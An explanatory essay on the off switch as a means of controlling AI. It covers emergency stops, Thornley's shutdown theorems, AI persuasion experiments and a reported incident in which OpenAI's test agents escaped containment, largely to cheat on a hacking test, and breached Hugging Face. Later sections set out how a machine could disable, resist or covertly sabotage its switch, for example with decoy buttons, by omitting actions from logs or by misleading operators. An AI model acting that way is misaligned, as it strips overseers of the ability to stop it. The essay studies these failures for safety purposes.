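# The accessible off switch as a means of controlling AI, and the proposal to test it regularly for sabotage

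## The off switch and the claim that it keeps a robot under control

An off switch is any means by which a person can stop a machine, such as a red button on the side of a robot, a breaker on a wall, or a command that ends a program in a data center. Dangerous machinery has had off switches for generations, and many people believe that a robot or AI system likewise stays under human control as long as it has a prominent off switch that someone can reach. Critics answer that a capable system could disable the switch, keep people from using it, or tamper with it without anyone noticing. One reply to the critics is to test the switch regularly.

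### How an emergency stop works

People who make this claim probably picture something like the emergency stop on an industrial robot. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, guidance from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, defines an emergency stop as the operation of a hardware circuit that overrides all the robot's other controls, cuts drive power to its actuators and stops every moving part. Actuators are the motors, or the hydraulic and pneumatic cylinders, that move the joints.

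The visible part of the switch is a wide red button, usually on a yellow background, that an operator can strike with the palm of a hand. Large machines have several. While the robot runs, a small current flows through closed contacts behind the button and keeps a contactor closed. The contactor is a heavy relay that connects the motors to their supply. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, which stops the current, opens the contactor and cuts power to the motors. On many robots, the loss of power also lets springs clamp brakes onto the joints so that the arm does not sag. Some machines brake under power before cutting the supply, because this stops a heavily loaded arm sooner. The button stays down until somebody twists or pulls it out, and even then the robot does not move until somebody gives a separate start command.

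Because the contacts are closed in normal running, a cut cable has the same effect as a press: the robot stops. Factories put up with the occasional needless stop that results. The circuit also bypasses the robot's software. OSHA distinguishes a control program, which defines what the robot can do at all, from an application program, which sets out its task, and the emergency stop relies on neither. This is useful because many of the hazards that OSHA describes start in software or electronics: errors in the control system, radio interference, a robot with several stored programs that calls up the wrong one and moves at a speed nobody expected. The person at the button does not have to know which of these has happened. (OSHA's text rests on a 1992 industry standard. Many newer robots route the stop signal through a dedicated safety controller, which does run software, though separately from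 the programs that move the arm.)

The arrangement has worked well, partly because nothing in an ordinary robot's program refers to the switch. According to OSHA, most industrial robots repeat what a person has taught them: a programmer moves the arm through a series of positions, the controller stores them, and the robot plays them back. The arm would follow the same path whether or not the emergency stop worked. The switch therefore fails only for ordinary reasons, such as corroded contacts, a cable crushed by a forklift, or a worker tired of needless stops who bridges the terminals with wire. None of these becomes more likely because the robot has begun to misbehave, so an engineer can learn a good deal from past failures about how reliably the switch will work when someone needs it.

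Even so, safety engineers do not rely heavily on the emergency stop. OSHA's list of devices for protecting people from a moving robot arm consists of mechanical and nonmechanical limits on its travel, presence sensors, fixed barriers and interlocked guards. The emergency stop appears instead among the installation requirements and in the glossary. Guards and sensors work without anyone's help, whereas an emergency stop works only after a person notices the danger and reacts. OSHA also describes an enabling device, a hand control that permits motion only while someone keeps it activated, so letting go stops the robot. Anyone who says that a reachable off switch is enough for control is relying on it more than the people who fit it to factory robots do.

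### The claim and its six premises

The off-switch claim is that a prominent, reachable off switch is enough to keep a robot or AI system under human control. In its strongest form, the claim is only that a person can stop whatever the machine is doing whenever they choose, however intelligent it is, because it runs on electricity that people supply. This allows that the machine may behave badly, or that someone may be harmed before the switch is pressed. Nobody has to understand why the machine is misbehaving to switch it off, which is appealing with AI systems because even their developers find their inner workings hard to interpret.

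For the conclusion to follow, six things have to be true at the moment of need:

1. Someone can reach the switch in time.
2. That person recognizes that the machine needs stopping.
3. That person is willing to press the switch.
4. The mechanism works, so that a press does cut the power or end the program.
5. The machine does not interfere with the switch or with the people who would use it.
6. Stopping the machine stops the harm.

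Making a switch prominent and reachable secures the first premise but does little for the rest. The claim needs all of them, so the switch may be only moderately reliable even if each premise is likely to hold. The chance that the switch keeps the robot under control is the chance that premise 1 holds, times the chance that premise 2 holds given premise 1, and so on. If each factor were 95%, the product would be about 74%; at 99% each, it would be about 94%. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the probabilities for an AI system in a real emergency.

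The premises seem to hold for a welding robot in a fenced cell. There are buttons around the cell, people can easily see that an arm swinging toward a colleague is a problem, and a needless stop interrupts production for only a few minutes. The robot cannot purposely interfere with being stopped. Even premise 6, that stopping the machine stops the harm, is nearly true. However, OSHA warns that stored energy can escape from a machine's power system and that grippers can drop their load. It also notes that electrically driven robots stop faster and more safely than hydraulic or pneumatic ones.

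Most of the problems with a more capable machine arise from premise 5. Interference is anything a machine does that makes people less likely to press its off switch, or makes the switch less likely to work. Disabling means breaking the switch in a way that an inspection or a test press would reveal, such as by tearing out a cable. Resisting means trying to prevent a particular shutdown, for example by blocking the way to the button or arguing with the person who is about to press it. Sabotage means covertly altering the switch so that it will fail when someone needs it. The hardest case is conditional sabotage, in which the switch works in every test and fails only in a real emergency.

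A machine that interferes can also make the other premises false. It could lock a door (premise 1), hide what it is doing (premise 2), talk the operator out of pressing the switch (premise 3), tamper with the circuit (premise 4), or arrange for its work to continue on another computer (premise 6). Several factors in the product would then fall together, in exactly the situations where people want the switch. Corrosion in a switch contact, by contrast, is unrelated to the emergency. This seems to me the main reason the good record of emergency stops on factory machines is such weak evidence about AI systems.

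Premise 5 can hold either because the machine cannot interfere, like the welding robot, or because it can but has no tendency to. The usual word for the second condition is corrigibility, which means that a system lets its operators correct it or shut it down. In *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk, Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) explains it as people's ability to change an AI system's course when it pursues an unintended goal or when they change their minds about the goal. Corrigibility is a property of the machine, so improving the switch cannot supply it. Researchers do not expect it to come by default, because staying switched on helps a system achieve almost any goal.

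### Who has made the claim

People tend to make the off-switch claim in passing and rarely argue for it in detail. Some of them are claiming less than they seem to.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) considered the prospect of machines that think more intelligently than people in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture that the BBC broadcast on May 15 of that year. He mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep them subservient. He granted the off switch for the sake of argument and did not defend it, though the phrase on its own sounds like an early version of the claim. His sentence begins "Even if we could" and goes on to say that humanity would feel humbled all the same. The words "strategic moments" also presuppose that people would know when to turn off the power, which is premise 2.

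In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Its annex contains a model licence under which designers should build in "obvious" opt-out mechanisms, or "kill switches", consistent with reasonable design objectives. The off-switch claim likewise involves a prominent switch. The Parliament listed the switch alongside the designer's other duties and did not say that it would be enough.

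In 2024 Hastings-Woodhouse described "Can't we just switch it off?" as a common reply to fears about AI. She cited Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had warned the same month that AI systems might soon become dangerous enough for people to think seriously about unplugging them. She thought this defense might fail if systems learned to resist shutdown or to persuade their overseers not to attempt it.

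US President Donald Trump came closest to stating the claim. In an interview dated September 2, 2026, Bev Turner of the British channel GB News asked him about a worst case in which machines think for themselves and turn against humanity, and whether the guardrails were in place. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026), he replied, "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear." He then spoke of not liking a particular robot and stopping it. (Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* adds a "Boom" after the gear that is not in the transcript.) Trump described someone who notices a bad robot, wants it stopped, and has a device that works. But Turner had asked about machines that turn on people, and such a machine is the most likely to interfere with the device. Trump assumed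 premise 5 without giving a reason for it.

Senator Bernie Sanders objected a week later, in a post that The Poke's *Donald Trump was asked how he’d stop AI destroying humanity* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that there would be no "little gear" to protect humanity from an uncontrolled AI, and called for an immediate pause in development. Axios made the more practical objection that no actual red button exists for AI. A company can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many computers, and no single switch shuts them all down.

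### Stopping, pausing and deleting

Switching off an AI system can mean stopping, pausing or deleting it. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a running copy is a program that loads the file and computes with it. Stopping the system ends the running copy but leaves the file in place, so anyone with access can start the model again. Pausing suspends the work and keeps its state so the system can resume where it left off. Deleting destroys the weights, which is final only if no other copy exists.

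Companies use all of these. Axios reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rebuilt its emergency procedure after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A monitoring system now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The argument therefore depends somewhat less on premise 3, because staff pause by default and need a reason not to. OpenAI says it wants shutdown to become fully autonomous for severe problems.

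Even a simple stop command can vary in scope. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. The company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios does not mention an independent test of that claim.

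Halting training stops a developer from making or changing a model, but has no effect on copies already in use. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions that in 2024 the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided for halting training or even deleting weights if the company could not meet certain safety and security standards. The pause that Sanders demanded would halt training across the industry. Such a pause is a decision about which systems should exist, and people can favor it even if they believe that every existing system has a working off switch.

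An operator who can restart a system tomorrow has less to lose by stopping it today, so a reversible stop should be easier to order than a deletion. But a stop that leaves the weights on a disk protects people only until someone restarts the model. The essay *Stopping Superintelligence* treats the question of how much has to be off as a problem of identity. People think of themselves as ending at the skin, but a machine may build other machines and set them to work, or hand tasks to other agents. Someone could switch off the original and find its helpers still running. Premise 4 would then hold, because the mechanism worked, but premise 6 would fail.

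### The proposal to test the switch

Supporters of regular testing partly agree with the critics, since they do not assume that the switch works. Their answer is to have someone press it on a schedule, check that the machine stops, and repair whatever has gone wrong.

Regular testing is a long-standing practice for industrial machinery. OSHA calls for a program of regular inspections that includes the robot manufacturer's recommendations, and recommends that employers document each inspection and who did it. For the emergency stop itself, the interval can be as short as a month. Engineers use the term "proof test" for a periodic test of a safety device that is meant to reveal faults that don't show in normal operation. Emergency stops need such tests because they are idle nearly all the time. A broken wire in the circuit is noticed because it stops the robot. But if the contacts of the contactor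 have welded together, the motors still receive power as normal, and nobody finds out until somebody presses the button and the arm keeps moving.

The proposal extends this case for testing from premise 4 to premise 5. If a machine has cut the cable or deleted the shutdown command, the next test will fail, and the operators will learn both that the switch is broken and that the machine is a cause for concern. With a test every Monday, a disabled switch can go unnoticed for a week at most. This extension from worn parts to deliberate tampering is hard to credit to any one person. OSHA's stated reasons for inspection are component malfunction, breakage and unpredicted movement, and they don't include a machine working against its own switch.

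Some AI developers already test whether deliberate sabotage can defeat the monitors that are supposed to raise the alarm. Axios reports that Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks against its automated monitoring, 10 times each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and the monitoring caught only 8 every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. These exercises concern premise 2, whether anyone would recognize the need to stop the system, and not whether the off switch would work. They still show why it is worth testing a safeguard against deliberate attacks as well as wear.

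A test press is a good way to detect a disabled switch. It is much less effective against conditional sabotage, where the sabotaged switch is meant to pass every test, and its value then depends on whether the machine can tell a test from an emergency. A successful press also does not establish premise 6, because a machine can stop on command while work it has started elsewhere continues. An ordinary scheduled test cannot check the premises about people either, because the tester is already standing at the switch, has instructions to press it, and loses nothing by doing so.

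## Whether people will press the switch in time

The off-switch claim depends partly on people. Someone must be able to reach the switch in time, recognize that the machine needs stopping, and be willing to press it. Any of these conditions can fail even if the switch works and the machine has never tampered with it.

### Machines that act faster than their operators

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that people can always step in and change what machines are doing because people make them. This assumption is close to the off-switch claim. Wiener's objection applies even to a machine that doesn't resist. He argued that machines act much faster than people, so people may understand what a machine was doing only after it has finished. They may then act too late, like a driver who sees a wall and brakes but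 still hits it.

Wiener also worried that an operator with a working switch might lack the information to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. When a machine handles data faster than its makers can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

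Pressing the switch prevents a particular harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the machine < time until the harm.

Putting a red button within reach shortens only the time to stop the machine, which is often the smallest of the three.

An experiment on persuasion gives a rough idea of the difference in speed between people and AI systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had champion debaters and AI systems argue with members of the public by text. The debaters took about 95 seconds to reply and wrote 54 words on average, while the AI systems replied in under a second with 294 words. If an operator also needs 95 seconds to read an alert and decide what to do, an AI agent that takes one step per second will take 95 more steps before the operator presses the switch.

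Real agents are often slower, because they have to wait for other computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack by AI agents that July. Spread evenly over two days, that would be about six events a minute, nine in the 95 seconds a debater took to write one reply, or nearly 180 in half an hour. These figures are only a rough guide, because many agents were working at once and writing an argument is a different task from judging an alert. Judging an unfamiliar alert could easily take longer than writing a reply.

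### What OpenAI's staff saw before and after the attack

In the Hugging Face incident, people had the power to stop a group of AI agents and did not realize that they needed to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely in an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published the same day give this sequence:

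- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it.
- **July 5:** After an outage, staff open a security incident and take the affected service offline. The leaders in charge of the response do not grasp how much the agents have been communicating. Hacking tests resume on July 7.
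- **July 11 to 13:** The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. It knows that AI agents carried it out but not which model they run on.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's own data.
- **July 19:** An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems prompts an investigation. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face.
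- **July 20:** OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were the likely cause, informs Hugging Face and stops the test.

The finding came nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Staff acted quickly once they understood what was happening, so the delay was almost entirely in recognition, which is premise 2. (Shutting down everything related took longer, and OpenAI was still finding a running version of the model on July 29.)

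More monitoring might not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On June 27, for instance, the monitoring tool worked, and the people who investigated correctly identified the source but decided that the activity did not warrant a stop. The right decision was less obvious then than it is now, because security staff see many odd events that turn out to be harmless, and agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses. The next group of responders will probably find an unfamiliar kind of failure just as hard to recognize.

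The people who first notice the harm may also have no access to the switch. Hugging Face knew that AI agents were attacking it, but it could only close the routes they were using and replace the stolen credentials. OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know that they were attacking anyone.

Language models helped Hugging Face detect the attack by picking out real signals from routine noise. Hugging Face later used them to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. At first, commercial models refused to analyze the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

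### Pausing unless the alarm is false

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's monitor now pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. They must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The new rule should help when responders are uncertain, but it helps less when they are confident and wrong. The staff who looked at the June 27 alert had found an explanation for it, and under the new rule someone might have taken that explanation as proof of a false alarm.

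The 30 minutes also start only when the page arrives. According to OpenAI's technical report, the goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. If both steps take their full time, the pause comes an hour after the first sign. On July 11, agents shared stolen credentials with each other 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server. An alarm triggered by the leak could have reached staff too late to prevent the sharing.

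OpenAI says, however, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, which would have left plenty of time. The company made this estimate after the event, when its investigators had already used what they learned from the incident to make the monitoring better at finding this kind of behavior, so it is weaker evidence about the next unfamiliar problem. Monitoring also helps only where it is running, and in July OpenAI had monitors on many of its training runs but none on these tests.

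OpenAI is also building a system to end a test if the staff it pages do not respond. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. Like the guards and sensors around factory robots, this would remove the delay while a person decides, and any reluctance to act. The monitor would then have to recognize the problem. If it missed an attack, the automatic shutdown would not start, and if it raised a false alarm, the shutdown would stop useful work before anyone could object. OpenAI plans tiered responses, so presumably only the most severe alerts would trigger a shutdown without human approval.

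### Reasons not to press

Someone who recognizes a possible emergency may still hesitate, because stopping has a cost. Suppose a stop costs C, letting a real emergency continue would cost a further L, and the alarm has a chance p of being real. Stopping is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C. If a stop costs $1 million and letting the emergency continue would cost a further $200 million, the operator should press the switch whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 0.5%, so stopping would be the right policy even if 99 out of 100 alarms were false.

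Operators may wait for a higher chance of harm before pressing the switch if most of the loss would fall on others. In the same example, a company that expects to bear only a tenth of the loss would wait until the chance was above 5%. The July attack was such a case, since the break-in harmed Hugging Face, while an earlier stop would have delayed OpenAI's research. OpenAI's account of June 27 does not mention such a delay, so concern about it may have played no part in that decision. However, OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and it later paused some training as well.

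The loss from stopping a system, C, grows as people come to depend on it. A company can do without a hacking test for a month. But if an AI system were dispatching ambulances or balancing a power grid, switching it off could itself kill people, and an operator unsure whether an alarm was real would have good reason to wait, even with clear authority to order the shutdown. The best remedy is probably to keep a fallback, such as staff who still know how to do the work by hand. This lowers C, but it is expensive and gives up some of the savings that made the system attractive.

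Attachment could also make people reluctant to press the switch. Someone who lives with a companion robot, or has worked alongside an AI system for months, may feel that switching it off is unkind. People can warm to a system quickly. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated an AI system as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than professional fundraisers, after conversations that lasted a median of 10 minutes. Those ratings don't amount to attachment, and nobody asked the participants to switch anything off.

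### Whether an AI system could talk the operator out of it

A system can resist shutdown by persuading the person at the switch not to press it, even if the switch works. The best evidence on how persuasive a system might be comes from the same research, by a group based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.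 In later experiments, 43 of them returned after coaching against the AI, and professional canvassers took part.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
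| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among those who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The final experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

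The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held an AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

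None of the experiments studied shutdown decisions. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, whereas a trained operator would have logs to check and a procedure to follow. The AI systems argued because the researchers had instructed them to, so the results don't show whether a system would try to prevent its own shutdown. In the policy experiments, the AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but this drop matters less for a shutdown because an operator decides within minutes.

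Under OpenAI's rule, a persuasive system would have to convince the responders that the alert was false. The responders could guard against this by deciding from logs and the monitor's findings, without talking to the system. Slowing the system's messages would probably help less, because even at human speed the AI was as persuasive as champion debaters who had practiced against it.

### Arnold and Scheutz's case for testing before an emergency

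In 2018 Arnold and Scheutz, two researchers at Tufts University, argued in *The “big red button” is too late* that designers were focusing on the wrong moment. They granted that engineers might build a button that a machine has no incentive to disable, but people would still need to know when to press it. If they wait until the machine misbehaves, it has already done some damage, and the button gives them no way to predict the misbehavior so they can press it earlier.

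One of their examples is a self-driving car that continues to learn on the road. Slowing down for pedestrians waiting at intersections makes its trips longer, so it gradually loses the ability to classify these pedestrians correctly and reaches its destinations sooner. A passenger might notice nothing wrong until the car sped through an intersection where someone was about to cross.

Arnold and Scheutz propose an "ethical core", a layer of software beneath the AI system that the system can neither detect nor alter. At random intervals, the core matches a simulation to the machine's current surroundings and copies the AI system. The original keeps working while the copy runs in the simulation, where the core presents it with a situation that has a clearly right response. If the copy responds well, the core discards it and the original continues until the next test. If the copy fails, the core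 shuts down both, first putting any physical robot into a state where cutting the power is safe.

This would not depend on any of the three premises about people, since nobody has to be near a switch, notice a problem or overcome any reluctance. The shutdown also follows a simulated offense instead of a real one. But the core can detect only the kinds of misconduct that its scenarios cover, and the copy must be unable to tell the simulation from reality. The paper acknowledges that realistic scenarios are hard to produce and that passing does not guarantee good behavior. It favors systems with explicit principles that let people predict their behavior, and proposes the core for systems that are too opaque for this.

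Arnold and Scheutz treat the copy as harmless because it acts only inside the simulation. But OpenAI's agents were also in a test environment in the July attack, and the harm came from the test. Continual testing of a capable system therefore needs reliable containment, or each test adds a risk.

Even a late stop can prevent the harm a machine would have gone on to do, which is a simple reply to the title of Arnold and Scheutz's paper. Wiener's factory owner would still benefit greatly from stopping production six months late, because every further day adds to the pile of bottles. OpenAI's stop on July 20 came too late for Hugging Face, but it came only a day after agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Arnold and Scheutz accept the point and would keep the button as "one form of back-up".

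The reply is weaker when the harm is quick and permanent. By July 13 the agents had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and switching them off a week later could not undo that. Limiting the damage is also not the same as keeping the machine under control. OpenAI could probably have stopped its agents at any time that weekend if anyone there had known that they needed to be stopped.

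## Why a machine with a goal may interfere with its off switch

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff were slow to realize that they needed to stop the agents. Premise 5 of the off-switch claim concerns a different failure, in which people try to stop a machine and the machine interferes. The main argument for expecting this rests on only two assumptions, that the machine chooses actions that help it achieve a goal and that it can do nothing more for the goal once it is off. The argument applies even if the machine is not hostile or afraid of dying.

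### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot whose owner has told it to fetch a cup of coffee. As Hastings-Woodhouse retells it, the robot disables its own off switch so that nothing can keep it from getting the coffee. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so the robot has a reason to stay on even though nobody has given it a survival instinct.

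Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and failing is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and disabling the switch costs 0.01 in time and energy. If disabling always works and nothing else can go wrong, the robot can expect the following:

- Leaving the switch alone yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.
- Disabling the switch yields 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

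A robot that picks the action with the higher expected value therefore disables the switch. With these figures, it would do so whenever the chance of being switched off was above 1%. The calculation would be the same for a robot delivering parcels or computing digits of pi.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with other goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving, gaining resources and keeping their final goals unchanged. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Bostrom was cautious about survival. In a passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, he expects agents to care about it "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

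His caution is reasonable, because small changes to the example can remove the motive. Suppose whoever switches the robot off always restarts it ten minutes later, and late coffee is worth 0.95. Leaving the switch alone then yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995, which is better than disabling it. A second robot that could finish the delivery might have the same effect, if the first robot's goal is for the coffee to arrive, no matter who brings it.

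Rewarding the robot for being switched off can remove its reason to interfere, but the right size of reward is hard to find. A reward of 0.5 is too small, because leaving the switch alone yields only 0.95. A reward of 1 works because the robot gets 1 whether or not anyone presses the switch, and interfering would only reduce its total. With a reward of 1.5, the robot does best by getting itself switched off. If that also takes 0.01 off its total, it gets 1.49, compared with 1.05 for leaving the switch alone. In this example, the robot leaves the switch alone only if the reward is between 0.90 and about 1.01.

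The right reward for being switched off also changes as the robot works. If it spills half the coffee and the delivery is now worth only 0.5, a reward of 1 makes it try to get its off switch pressed. That may be unsafe, because the quickest way to get someone to press the switch may be to do something alarming.

### Disabling, resisting and sabotage

These sums give the robot a reason to interfere but do not determine how. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) lists several ways besides blocking the button. A machine could hide behavior that people would object to, mislead them with arguments, make promises or threats, get other agents to block the button, set up a decoy button, or create versions of itself that do not respond to the real one. Most of these fit one of the three forms of interference, but some are hard to classify.

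If the coffee robot rolls behind a cabinet when it sees someone coming to switch it off, it is resisting, because the switch still works and the robot is avoiding one particular shutdown. Always parking with its button against a wall is closer to disabling, because nobody can ever reach the button, even though the circuit is undamaged. An inspector would notice this immediately. A machine that hides its conduct, for example by leaving actions out of its logs, is harder to classify. It acts covertly, as in sabotage, but does not change the switch. Resisting is probably the better word, although the machine acts before anyone has thought of shutting it down.

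Arguing against a shutdown is hard to distinguish from ordinary helpfulness. A robot holding a steel beam above a worker should warn the operator that cutting the power could drop the beam. The warning makes the operator less likely to press the switch, so a broad definition would count it as interference, even though any sensible operator would want to hear it. Thornley's list includes only misleading arguments, so it leaves out those that are true but one-sided, such as an accurate account of a shutdown's downsides that omits the reason for the alarm. A better test may be whether the machine would volunteer facts in favor of the shutdown just as readily, though an operator cannot find that out from a single conversation.

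Neglect is a similar borderline case. Suppose a maintenance robot notices that the contacts in its own off switch are corroding, and neither cleans them nor tells anyone. This is not strictly sabotage, because the robot has altered nothing. Thornley's definition of a shutdownable agent does not require the agent to repair its button, but an earlier paper on the same problem, by Nate Soares and colleagues, includes repair in corrigibility. If the robot's job is to look after switches, its neglect has the same effect as tampering and seems to deserve the same name, whereas a cleaning robot that passes the same switch has done nothing wrong, because maintaining switches is not its job.

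A machine that replaces its off switch with a decoy button has either disabled the switch or sabotaged it, depending on what happens when someone presses the button. If nothing happens, the switch is disabled, and the next test will reveal this. But the machine could instead detect the press and stop voluntarily, so the test would succeed even though the operator could no longer force the machine to stop. This is conditional sabotage, because the machine could ignore a real attempt to shut it down.

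### Thornley's three theorems

The coffee robot has a crude scoring rule, but Thornley shows that a wider class of agents, including some that do not maximize expected value, have similar reasons to interfere with their off switches. The shutdown problem, as Thornley calls it, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

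The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these actions change only the chance of a press. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one. Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
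2. It predicts what would follow from each action and chooses on that basis.
3. It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
4. Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a lower one.

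An agent could avoid this result by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. The theorem keeps conditions 1 and 5 and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between A and B, and prefers C to A, it must also prefer C to B.

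Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and in either it can discover from 0 to 5 facts. To do its job, it must prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4, it must therefore prefer a long life with 5 facts to the short life with 3. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about how long it runs, and so often a reason to influence the shutdown button.

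The Third Theorem covers cases where tampering with the button uses up time or energy. Thornley again assumes completeness and conditions 1 and 5. He also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it achieves its goals at each step and about when someone presses the button, and that it is patient enough to give up some success now for more later. Such an agent will sometimes accept a loss at an earlier step to prevent or cause a press at a later one, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss.

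For instance, a reasonably patient fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it places no value on an extra day without discoveries, it will also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow and discover 101 facts then. This is awkward for designers because patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Since the theorems are conditional, anyone who expects a machine to leave its switch alone must expect it to violate at least one condition. For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help. At first glance, no condition clearly meets both tests. An agent that violated condition 2 could not think even one step ahead, and condition 6 seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. An impatient agent will sacrifice less to interfere with its switch, but it is also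 less useful.

It is natural to deny Condition 3, because developers could train a machine to dislike tampering. They might put it in situations where it can block a person's way to the button, and penalize it when it does. Thornley worries that the machine may learn only to stay out of the way, and still be willing to mislead people or build a decoy. The dislike may also be too weak. If it subtracts an extra 0.2 when the coffee robot tampers, disabling the switch yields 0.79 and the robot leaves it alone. But if an unusually valuable delivery is worth 10, leaving the switch alone yields 9.00 and disabling it yields 9.79, so the robot disables it.

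A critic probably has the best case against completeness. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after learning that the law job pays $100 more. People are not useless for having such gaps in their preferences, so a machine with gaps between short and long lives might not be useless either. Thornley is exploring whether training could produce them. (Another proposal, which violates condition 1, adjusts the machine's reward so that it always stays indifferent to the button.)

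### Goals, knowledge and access

The argument does not apply to many existing machines. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind. It almost certainly does not know that people can shut it down, and it has no means of preventing them. People can therefore shut it down whenever they want, whatever goals one attributes to it.

*Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a Human Progress essay named after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, disputes the coffee argument. It points out that chess programs play to win, but none resists being unplugged just before checkmate. The essay argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, which people mistakenly attribute to machines. Living things must survive to reproduce, whereas developers choose which AI systems to keep and can select obedient ones. The essay accepts that AI systems might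 evolve to resist shutdown if they copied themselves and competed without supervision.

The chess example shows that skill in pursuing a goal does not by itself produce interference. But the coffee argument does not depend on evolution or fear, and the chess program meets none of the conditions it does depend on. The program's goal does not extend beyond the game, it has no information about the plug, and it can only output moves.

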